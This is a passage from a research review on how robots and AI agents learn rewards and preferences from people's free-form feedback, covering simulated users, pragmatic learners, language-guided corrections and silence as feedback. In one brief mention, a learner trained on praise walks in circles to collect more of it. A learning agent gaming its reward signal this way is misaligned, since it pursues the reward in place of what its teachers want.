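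A recorded message also depends on what the machine had just done. If a user criticized one agent for saving its changes too early, the message doesn't apply to an agent that waited. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore builds a simulated user from each recorded session. Its program lists what the person wanted, their criteria for accepting or rejecting the work, and the conditions under which they raised or dropped each request. The simulated user then objects to an early save only if the new agent makes one.

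They tested this on 89 sessions, all of which contained pushback. One agent was told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to, and another was told to avoid them. The second agent did better on 52 tasks, worse on 23, and the same on 14. Another simulator, which could only choose among the user's recorded messages, barely distinguished the two agents. It had no suitable message when an agent departed from the recorded session, and in 96% of its sessions it at some point accepted the work or told the agent to continue.

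The score in this test rises with the share of the user's goals that the agent achieved and falls with every extra message the user had to send. A talkative teacher helped the learner in the collecting game, but this test treats each message as a burden on the user, which suits people who came for working code. The simulated users still talked too much, and in about half of the replays they asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

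## How well do reward learners cope with freely phrased feedback?

The methods that train chatbots on follow-up messages change a model's answers directly, without estimating what the user values. A reward learner estimates those values, so researchers who know the true ones can measure how accurate the estimate is. Sumers and colleagues did this in the collecting game by replacing the human learner with a program. They recruited 148 new teachers through Prolific, a website for research participants, and paired each with one of three artificial learners for ten levels. The researchers assigned the preferences to be taught but let the teachers choose their own words.

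### Three learners in the collecting game

The literal learner interprets each message by its form, and the pragmatic learner adds two rules about what teachers leave unsaid. The third learner is a neural network with no built-in rules about form. It receives the words of the message and a count of what the robot has just collected, and predicts a value for each of the nine kinds of object. Sumers and colleagues trained it on 388 rounds from the human games. They made a version of each round for each of the 36 reward functions by swapping the colours and shapes in both the objects and the messages.

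The scores are percentages of the best possible result, averaged over the ten levels:

| Learner | Recorded messages | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points across both tests (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9), and with live teachers it came within 1.5 points of the human learners. It is hard to say whether it understood the messages as well as people did, because people and programs had different advantages. Only the human learners saw their score and running bonus after each round. But the researchers had given the literal and pragmatic learners lists of colour and shape words, and all three programs chose the set of objects they rated highest, while people had to steer to the objects with arrow keys in eight seconds.

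All three programs scored higher with live teachers than with recorded messages. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but the benefit of live teaching grew over the ten levels (p = .02). Unlike the people whose messages were recorded, live teachers can respond to the program's own mistakes.

### What teachers leave unsaid

The first pragmatic rule covers neutral messages such as "pink circles". The literal learner detects no sentiment in this message and scores it 0, so it estimates with fairly high confidence that pink circles are worth nothing. If the teacher then writes "pink circles are great", which the learner scores at +15, the weight for pink circles rises only to 7.4, whereas it would have reached 14.7 without the first message. The pragmatic learner scores every neutral message at +15, so its weight reaches 14.7 from "pink circles" alone.

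The second rule lowers the weights of all features that a message is not about. It relies on teachers' habit of talking about what matters for the next choice. In this game that was mostly what to collect, so a colour that nobody mentioned was probably not worth picking up.

The same rule can mislead the learner when teachers talk about what to avoid. After "I think Yellow is bad", it lowers the weights of pink and blue objects as well as yellow ones. After "Not a good move", it lowers the weights of the objects the robot left behind, which may include the ones the teacher wanted. These errors had little effect here because negative descriptions were rare. The rule might do more harm than good with the video-game players who passed advice down a chain, because they mentioned losing more often than winning.

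### How much each form taught

To compare the forms of feedback, Sumers and colleagues drew messages at random from all the recorded games, along with what the robot had just collected. They tested the learner on 100 new levels after each message. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2 with only descriptions, 50.4 with only evaluations, 31.7 with only instructions and 52.5 with all the messages mixed.

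The two extra rules helped most with descriptions, on which the literal learner scored only 40.6. But in the mushroom game of Sumers and colleagues, pragmatic inference helped mainly with instructions, because that learner modeled the guide's reasons for recommending a particular mushroom. The benefit of pragmatic inference therefore depends on which speech habit the learner models and how often teachers have that habit.

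Instructions probably did badly because "top left" refers to five objects of mixed value, and the learner spreads credit over all of them. The score for evaluations may overstate how much they teach a beginner. Teachers mostly evaluated once the learner was doing well, so the recorded "good job" often followed a round in which the robot had collected valuable objects. Early in a lesson the robot has collected fewer of these, so the same words would teach it less.

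The neural network learned part of the distinction between forms of feedback from the data. It linked "pink" to pink objects whatever the robot had done, and it applied praise and criticism to the objects the robot had collected. But it failed on descriptions with negative sentiment, which were rare in its training data. The network averages each message's words and ignores their order. In most of its training messages, a colour word probably named something good, and "bad" probably criticised a round. It had few examples of what the two mean together. Sumers and colleagues expect more data to help.

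The network's rank also depended on the test. It scored lower than the literal learner on recorded messages from one teacher at a time, about the same when taught live, and higher on messages mixed from many teachers. Sumers and colleagues suspect that individual teachers' quirks lower the network's score, and that these quirks matter less in a mixture. A household robot usually has only a few teachers, so the live result is the better guide to how the network would do there.

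### Vague warnings and indirect orders

Newer systems use large language models to interpret remarks, so they don't need hand-made word lists. *QuickLAP* combines what a user says with a physical correction, such as a turn of the steering wheel in a simulated car. One call to the language model picks out the features that the remark concerns. A second call suggests how much each weight should change and how confident the system should be in that suggestion. Each weight then changes by

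(σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here ΔΦ is how much the steering changed the feature, μ is the change the remark suggests, and σ² is the uncertainty of that suggestion. Λ measures how strongly the learner resists changing its old weight, and it is low for features the remark concerns. If Λ is 1 and confidence is 0.9, the remark gets about 99% of the influence and the steering 1%. At a confidence of 0.5 the two have equal influence, and at 0.1 the steering gets 99%.

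The researchers first tested how well this method handles different phrasings. They wrote six remarks, all meant to keep the car away from traffic cones, and paired them with simulated steering. The table gives the average error in the learned weights after four corrections.

| Remark | Error |
|---|---|
| "Steer clear of the cone." | 0.167 |
| "Avoid the obstacle." | 0.188 |
| "Watch out for that thing." | 0.206 |
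| "Stay away from that thing." | 0.207 |
| "Stay away from construction zones." | 0.209 |
| "Be careful." | 0.277 |
| No remark, steering only | 0.51 |

The vague remark "Be careful" produced about two thirds as much improvement as "Steer clear of the cone." The language model also received information about how the steering had changed each feature, which makes "be careful" fairly easy to interpret when the car has just swerved away from a cone. Without that information, the system did much worse on vague remarks. All six remarks were warnings, so the test doesn't show how the system handles praise or general statements of taste.

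Two user studies replaced these scripted remarks with people's own speech. Twelve expert users corrected a robot arm, and 15 non-experts corrected the simulated car. They chose their own words, but the researchers had asked them to speak as well as steer and had shown them which behaviour to teach.

A version that updated its weights from language alone did about as well as the full system in the simulations and with the experts, but it had a significantly higher error with the non-experts (p = .015). The non-experts often gave indirect orders such as "move to the right lane", which does not correspond to any one feature. The collecting game would class this as an instruction, the form from which the pragmatic learner also learned least. The full system could put less weight on such remarks and rely on the steering.

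It also coped with some plain mistakes. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and another said "coin" instead of "cone". The non-experts found the full system more understandable than learning from steering alone, but not significantly easier to use.

### Typed corrections after practice

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tested its system, FLEX, with 12 people, five of whom had little or no experience with robots. Participants first practised two corrections on a different task in a ten-minute tutorial. They then watched a simulated robot arm carry a cup of coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball, and could compare its path with the correct one. They typed corrections in their own words over five rounds per task. Here too, the researchers assigned the preferences, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics.

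Each participant used FLEX and two simpler systems. One could only add features to the robot's list, and the other started with a long list and could only remove features. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding what they meant. They also thought it performed the task better than the system that only added features. Differences in ease of use were not significant.

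In a separate test, the researchers combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real robot arm. FLEX had learned the intended reward function by the end of each sequence, so the corrections were good enough to identify the right features. FLEX uses language only for that purpose; from "Stay even further away from the laptop", for example, it learns only that laptops matter.

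The assigned preferences also suited the system. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense, and the researchers acknowledge that it struggles with personal or counterintuitive preferences. Most people would agree that a lit candle should stay away from tissues, so a language model can fill in what a vague correction leaves out. Common sense would help less if a user wanted her coffee right beside the laptop.

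In one of the paper's examples, approval hides a misunderstanding. A phone lies next to a laptop, and the robot avoids both because it has learned to avoid laptops. The user sees nothing wrong and writes "Good, don't spill on my laptop." The error appears only when the phone is there without the laptop. A learner that took the praise as confirmation would become more certain of an incomplete rule.

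### Whose words, and whose preferences?

Two other studies from 2026 gave people more freedom, although neither system infers a weighted reward function. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 20 people gave a robot unconstrained feedback and could interrupt it at any time. A language model paraphrased their remarks before storing them, so an instruction with exact coordinates for grabbing a handle might become "move to the door handle".

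The system then grouped remarks from different people and removed repetitive or contradictory ones. This makes sense for learning a skill such as opening a door, which works much the same way for everyone. It would be a poor way to learn preferences, because two owners who disagree about where a robot should charge may both be right about what they want.

In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis for their own preferences. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen, then said or typed what they thought in comments of 4 to 226 words. A language model turned the comments into rules for the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it should announce what it was doing.

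| Study | Wording | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues, live game | Free, typed between rounds | Assigned |
| *QuickLAP*, user studies | Free speech, requested alongside steering | Assigned and shown beforehand |
| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | Free, typed after two practice corrections | Assigned and shown alongside |
| Christie and colleagues | Free, at any time | Not tested, since the robot learned skills |
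| Shankar and colleagues | Free speech or text, on request | Participants' own |

None of these studies tests a reward learner on people who choose when to speak and express their own preferences. Assigning preferences is useful because it lets researchers compare the learned weights with the true ones. But someone who has just watched the correct path only has to describe how the robot's path differs from it. The owner of a household robot may have no such path in mind and discover what she wants only by watching the robot. Users of coding agents often seem to do this, judging by how much of their pushback is ordinary steering. The reward-learning studies therefore show how well people can put a known preference into words, which is probably easier than working out a preference while the robot acts.

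Rules about people's own preferences are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the right answer. Shankar and colleagues asked participants and three occupational therapists to rate the finished rules, and both groups mostly approved. Ratings can reveal an obvious misunderstanding, but a participant may accept a rule that is only roughly right. The researchers did not compare the rules with those from another method.

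Free language took participants much less effort than choosing between pairs of options. A full set of comparisons would have required 153 choices, and participants managed about 41 in half an hour. Describing their preferences took just over six minutes. A questionnaire was even faster, at about four minutes, but someone has to write a new one for each robot and setting.

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), learning from comparative remarks also did better than learning from pairwise choices, with a 23.9% higher subjective score and 11.3% better time efficiency. The system is built only for comparative remarks, so the result is little evidence of how a learner would handle a mixture of forms.

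### When the correction is wrong

These systems mostly assume that a correction is sincere and accurate, but teachers make mistakes. One teacher, for example, gave the robot Charlie a false rule about treasure. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent should respond when a correction may be false. The agent can accept the correction, reject it, check for itself or ask the speaker.

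In one example, the agent has to put a saltshaker in a drawer and receives a correction saying that the saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. The agent gives this claim a 50% chance of being true. If the penalty for a wrong decision is 1, accepting and rejecting the claim both have an expected penalty of 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking, so the agent opens the cabinet. It finds only a glass bottle and a plate, so it rejects the claim.

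Cheng and colleagues used templates, not human participants, to generate 972 corrections for a text-based household simulation. They paired each true claim about an object's location with a false one, so an agent that accepts every correction is right exactly half the time. An agent that always checks is right every time, but only because the simulation lists everything in an opened container. These figures don't measure how often real users are wrong or how reliably a robot's camera would find an object.

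Later runs gave a more informative test of when checking a claim is worthwhile. Each action carried a penalty of 1, each question 1.75 and each wrong decision 6. With these penalties, an agent that is more than five sixths sure of a claim should accept it without taking even one step to check. Cheng and colleagues gave the agent a rough idea of where objects are usually kept, based on earlier games. This reduced the combined penalty for actions and questions by about half a unit per case, compared with an agent that started from even odds. The agent with this knowledge made four wrong decisions in 340 cases and four in another 308. The results did not settle whether looking is generally better than asking. Every agent completed every task, even the one that believed everything, so false corrections wasted time but never caused failure.

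The templates had neutral, doubtful and authoritative versions, but the agent also received each claim in a standard form, so the wording's tone could not affect its decision. Cheng and colleagues also note that their false claims might not resemble natural mistakes. Charlie's teacher had said that purple blocks were treasure, an overgeneralisation that the agent could not have confirmed by looking at one purple block. A mistaken statement about preferences is even harder to check. If the household robot's owner says "kitchen" when she means "living room", the robot cannot find the error by inspecting either room. It would have to ask her or wait for her next correction.

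## Which assumptions about feedback do these studies contradict?

A robot can learn from "no!" only if its designer has already decided what the word is evidence of. Designers have mostly treated feedback as a reward to collect, a judgement to predict, or a choice that reveals what the person wants. Each approach depends on assumptions about how people talk, and the studies of teaching language contradict several of those assumptions.

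### Reward, judgement or choice

If feedback is a reward, each "good" adds a point, each "bad" subtracts one, and the learner acts to earn the highest total over time. Sophie, the simulated cook, learned this way. The dog experiments of Ho and colleagues showed that such a learner may walk in circles to collect more praise.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which treats feedback as a judgement. A TAMER agent predicts how much the trainer would approve of each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future approval, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. This avoids the detours of the dog experiments, but it doesn't solve the problem of teachers who rewarded any step onto the path.

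Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat feedback as a choice among things the person could have said or done:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the person's choice, C is the set of options, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The reward function r scores behaviour, not sentences, so the grounding ψ translates each option into robot behaviour. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 people choose at random, and at very high values they always choose the best option. Researchers call this model noisily rational.

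Suppose the owner of the household robot can send it to the living room, which scores 11, or to the kitchen, which scores 3. If β is 0.25, she names the living room 88% of the time. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to these scores and the reverse, hearing "living room" raises the probability it assigns to her preferring the living room from 50% to 88%. If β were 0, the robot would learn nothing from her choice.

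The formula is hard to refute because its predictions depend mostly on C, ψ and β, which the designer chooses. For example, Jeon and colleagues ground a punishment in the behaviour the person expected, so "bad" means only that the robot fell short of expectations. This version is consistent with the finding that people judge the same step differently depending on what a dog did before. Jeon and colleagues also warn that designers may get the set of options wrong, since nobody can observe which alternatives a person considered.

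### How six common assumptions hold up

| Assumption | Where it appears | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers use one form of feedback | Systems that accept only ratings, commands or comparisons | False for most people |
| Feedback judges the last completed action | Sophie's learner, and TAMER over a short time window | False as a general rule |
| The scale stays fixed as the learner improves | Learners that treat feedback as a property of the action alone | False, but the correct replacement is uncertain |
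| Silence means approval | Systems that learn only from interruptions | False for many teachers |
| People mean exactly what they say | Literal learners | False for many orders and fragments, mostly true for descriptions |
| The person is always teaching | Pragmatic learners | False for most chatbot users, untested for people who live with a robot |

**One assumption is that people give feedback in only one form.** Sumers and colleagues and *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* both observe that earlier systems usually accept a single kind of input, although in their own studies most participants, or the teachers as a group, used more than one. Giving a robot only a reward button doesn't make the assumption true, because Sophie's players used the rewards to give orders. A few of the drone teachers did keep to one form.

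Knox and Stone relax the assumption that feedback refers to the last completed action by letting a judgement apply to a short stretch of recent behaviour. In their experience, trainers can label single actions when several seconds pass between them, but not when there are several actions per second. The window covers only past behaviour, so it can't account for remarks about an action the learner is about to take, like those of the dinosaur teachers. It would also have to be very long to account for the slowest reactions to the coffee robot. The assumption is safest where people can respond only after each action, as in the collecting game. No one has measured how often people comment in advance when they can speak at any time.

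The studies contradict the assumption that trainers judge actions on a **fixed scale**. Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and they chose a learning method that could adapt to the change. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that changing standards can be good teaching. A trainer may reward a flawed action because it is an improvement, then punish it once the learner can do better. Suppose one teacher gave a step +24 at first and −18 later, which were the median responses to the formerly bad and formerly good dogs. A learner that averaged the two would score the step at +3 and treat it as nearly neutral. The advantage formula could replace the fixed scale, but it only partly fits the dog experiment.

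**Silence as approval.** In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), volunteers trained a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment on Mechanical Turk, sometimes with a robot, a snake or an arrow in place of the dog. The table counts training sessions.

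| When the trainer usually responded | Volunteers | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|
| After right and wrong moves | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Only after right moves | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Only after wrong moves | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Rarely | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Silence clearly meant approval only for trainers who usually responded to wrong moves but not to right ones, and hardly any trainers did this. Silence was much more often a criticism. For example, a trainer might stay silent after 10% of the moves she thinks are right and 90% of those she thinks are wrong, and misjudge 8.5% of moves, the average error rate that Loftin and colleagues estimated for the volunteers. If right and wrong moves are equally common, her silence is about five times as likely to follow a wrong move as a right one.

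The volunteers are an unusual group because the researchers recruited many of them from dog-training forums, where people commonly reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. The meaning of silence can also depend on the learner. In Wang and colleagues' study, silence was a much more reliable sign of approval for the strong robot arm than for the weak one.

Telling trainers how an agent will interpret silence may be an easy way to settle what their silence means. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, collected feedback from 26 people on an agent playing a Pac-Man game. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), the researchers told trainers that the agent would take silence as positive or as negative, and this changed what the trainers' silence meant. The learner then had to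 interpret silence the same way to perform well. This could work for a person who has agreed to train a robot, but someone who has walked away from it will be silent regardless of the instructions.

**Literal wording.** Jeon and colleagues give the example of "Do not go into the water." A robot could obey this order by standing still, but a person who wanted that would have said so. In the mushroom game, reasoning about the guide's motives helped with orders but not with descriptions. Literal interpretation is therefore a reasonable default for descriptions such as "spotted is +1" but a poor one for orders such as "top left". None of these studies measured how often politeness or irony changes the meaning of a remark, though the salad videos showed that at least some people encourage a robot after it fails.

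These studies contradict the assumption that people who give feedback are **always teaching**. Most people who correct a chatbot want a better answer, and the coffee robot's customers wanted coffee. Even people who have agreed to teach sometimes give an order only to test the learner. But whether people mean to teach may matter less when they give simple ratings. Loftin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trainers gave nearly the same feedback whether they thought the agent could learn or thought they were judging a fixed performance. It is unknown whether the same is true of free speech, or of someone who has lived with a robot for months.

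### What the form of a remark gives away

Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. This treats the pieces as independent given the reward function, and it ignores that the person first chose which form of feedback to use.

Suppose a teacher in the collecting game gives a description in 70% of episodes when the learner does badly and in 20% when it does well. The learner can't see its score and initially assigns each possibility a 50% probability. A description then makes "doing badly" 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely as "doing well", which raises the probability of "doing badly" to 78% before the learner has processed the content. Without a description, that probability falls to 27%.

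Suppose the learner has just collected pink squares and blue circles, and the teacher writes "pink squares are valuable". The content covers only the pink squares, but if the round went badly, the blue circles are probably the cause. Say each blue circle is worth −5 points if the round went badly and +5 if it went well. A learner that ignores the form of the message expects 0 points from the next blue circle and has no reason to avoid it. A learner that uses the form infers a 78% chance that the round went badly, so it expects 0.22 × 5 − 0.78 × 5 = −2.8 points and avoids the circle.

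This inference depends on the two percentages being accurate. If the teacher actually describes in 40% of episodes regardless of how well the learner does, a description is no evidence about performance. But the learner would still become 78% sure it had failed each time the teacher explained something, and might give up objects that she likes. The teacher might also describe because the learner will soon be on its own, as the mushroom guides did. A description can therefore indicate poor performance, a long horizon or both, and the learner has to weigh these explanations.

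Jeon and colleagues tested a similar inference, which they call meta-choice, with simulated people. A robot crosses a grid that contains lava, and the person can either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction leads through lava, so a sensible person switches the robot off. A robot that considers that the person could have corrected it instead becomes more certain that lava is bad. In another layout, the person corrects the robot instead of switching it off, which is evidence that reaching the goal matters.

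In the same experiments, a robot that assumed people chose the type of feedback deliberately drew wrong conclusions and performed badly when the simulated people picked between the two types at random. When they chose with at least moderate care, it made little difference whether the robot had estimated that care correctly. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the assumption for people who choose the type of feedback poorly. Real teachers do seem to choose the type for a reason, judging by how they responded to errors and to the horizon. But the formula may not capture that reason, because it leaves out the effort of explaining unless the designer adds it.

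### Repairs and their costs

A learner can accept several forms without asking why the teacher chose one of them. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), use one objective for instructions and evaluations. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, by much the same group, also combines the two in a single likelihood. The learner in the first paper looks for weights w that produce a high total when each piece of feedback contributes one of these terms:

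- An instruction to take action a in situation s contributes log π(a | s; w).
- An evaluation f of action a in situation s contributes f · log π(a | s; w).

Here π is the probability that the learner would choose the action if it had those weights. An evaluation of +1 has the same effect as an order to take the action. An evaluation of −1 makes the action less likely but doesn't single out an alternative.

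Hsiung and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers in a grid of 50 cells, where the learner had to reach a goal and avoid prohibited rooms. The learner did both fairly well with every mixture of instruction and evaluation they tried. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the learner reach the goal, so they call 70% instruction and 30% evaluation the best compromise. The simulated teachers switched between the two forms at random, and Hsiung and colleagues expect real teachers, who choose more systematically, to do better. They also doubt that real teachers always follow the noisily rational formula, because teaching styles differ.

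The method worked less well when the teacher's standards changed. When simulated teachers judged each action against the learner's current behaviour, learners that looked far ahead reached the goal but broke many rules, while short-sighted learners broke few rules but rarely reached the goal. This is a concern because the dog trainers' feedback also depended on the learner's behaviour. However, all the simulated teachers with changing standards also looked far ahead, while the successful evaluators considered only the immediate action, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference caused the trouble.

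This objective doesn't include descriptions. The group's other paper reports that learning was faster and better when teachers could give feedback about which rooms were acceptable rather than how to move through each room. Feedback about a whole room is close to a description, so a system that leaves out general statements probably learns somewhat more slowly.

A more ambitious fix is to learn each teacher's habits. Loftin and colleagues built a learner called SABL that treats feedback as evidence, possibly mistaken, about which action the trainer wants. In their first study with volunteers, 53% of SABL's sessions ended with every action correct. The figure was 17% for a learner similar to TAMER, which averaged numerical rewards and ignored silence, and 19% for one that counted silence as a reward of zero. The improvement seems to have come from treating feedback as evidence of what the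 trainer wants instead of as a numerical reward. It isn't evidence that interpreting silence helps, because SABL's model assumed that trainers were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions, so it learned nothing from silence.

The second study did test silence, using a version of SABL called I-SABL that estimated from each trainer's record what their silence meant. I-SABL learned every action in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. Most of these trainers had experience with dogs and rewarded right moves only, so the benefit would probably be smaller for the Mechanical Turk workers, who usually responded to both right and wrong moves. The method also needs trainers to be consistent, and in the first study 84.7% of sessions followed a single strategy throughout.

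Sumers and colleagues similarly estimate the speaker's aim when they infer the horizon and the reward function together. Each additional unknown makes this harder by multiplying the combinations a learner has to consider after every message. With the collecting game's 36 reward functions, six possible horizons and four habits of silence, there would be 864. A computer can easily handle that many, but it also has to compare the message with everything else the teacher might have said. The mushroom guides had only 25 messages to choose from. For free speech, a designer would have to approximate the set of possible messages, and a mistake in that set would change what the learner infers.

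### Is it safer to assume that people aren't teaching?

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) argue against assuming that people teach at all. They distinguish a "pedagogic" person, who acts so that the robot will learn, from a "literal" one, who just pursues the goal. "Literal" here describes the person's aim, not their wording.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees the person take the pavement. It becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is literal, and certain if it assumes the person is pedagogic. That certainty is unjustified if the person wasn't trying to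 teach.

Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two possible mistakes is never worse than the other. Let T be a person who teaches and N one who doesn't, and let R_T and R_N be robots that make the best use of what each of them does. U is the payoff that person and robot share, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference:

U(T, R_T) ≥ U(T, R_N) ≥ U(N, R_N) ≥ U(N, R_T)

The first inequality holds because R_T is the best robot for T. The second holds because T acts to help R_N, so T does at least as well with R_N as N would. The third holds because R_N is the best robot for N. So mistaking a teacher for a non-teacher, U(T, R_N), is at least as good as mistaking a non-teacher for a teacher, U(N, R_T).

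The proof doesn't show that R_N is always better. If R_T were 95% accurate with people who teach and 60% accurate with people who don't, while R_N were 85% and 80% accurate, R_T would gain 10 points with the first group and lose 20 with the second, so it would be better on average if more than two thirds of people taught. Which one is better depends on the size of these gaps and on how many people teach, so Milli and Dragan also looked at real behaviour.

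They used demonstrations that 60 Mechanical Turk workers had given in an earlier experiment. Each worker moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the worker 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned the points scored by a learner who would watch them. With the first group, the robot that expected teaching did worse than the robot that didn't, as the theory predicts. Surprisingly, it was also slightly less accurate with the second group, though this difference was not statistically significant.

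Part of the explanation is that people vary. The model of a teacher fit only 70% of the second group better than the model of a non-teacher did. In simulations with that mixture, the robot that expected teaching dropped to 90% accuracy but still beat the other robot, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too. Milli and Dragan also gave the robot a mixed model that predicted people's moves much better, but its inferences didn't improve. A model can gain accuracy by predicting behaviour that doesn't depend on people's preferences. In language, for example, it could predict that users say "thanks" before they leave, which reveals little about what they value.

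It is unclear how far this objection applies to speech. A person can walk across a grid just to reach the goal, but someone who tells a robot that "pink squares are valuable" is almost certainly trying to inform it. In the live collecting game, the pragmatic learner outperformed the literal one, so assumptions about what teachers leave unsaid can help an agent learn from real people. However, that learner relied on two simple speech habits and was tested on only one game.

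Sumers and colleagues reply to Milli and Dragan more directly by inferring the horizon instead of assuming it. They let learners combine a guide's message with trial and error over 25 choices, and measured regret, the number of points lost compared with always choosing the best mushroom. Regret was 12.14 without advice, 10.23 for the literal learner and 9.55 for the learner that inferred the horizon. Learners that assumed a fixed horizon had a regret of 9.76 for a horizon of 1 and 9.67 for a horizon of 4. Both did better than the literal learner, which had no model of the speaker, even though the horizon they assumed was wrong for many of the guides.

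The comparison somewhat favours the pragmatic learners, because the researchers chose the value of β that worked best on the same messages. A bigger limitation is that they had asked all the guides to be helpful. The learner allows for speakers who look one step ahead or ten, but not for someone who isn't trying to inform it, such as a user who praises a chatbot to coax it into an improper answer. A designer could add that possibility, but Milli and Dragan's mixed model, which allowed for people who weren't teaching, did no better.
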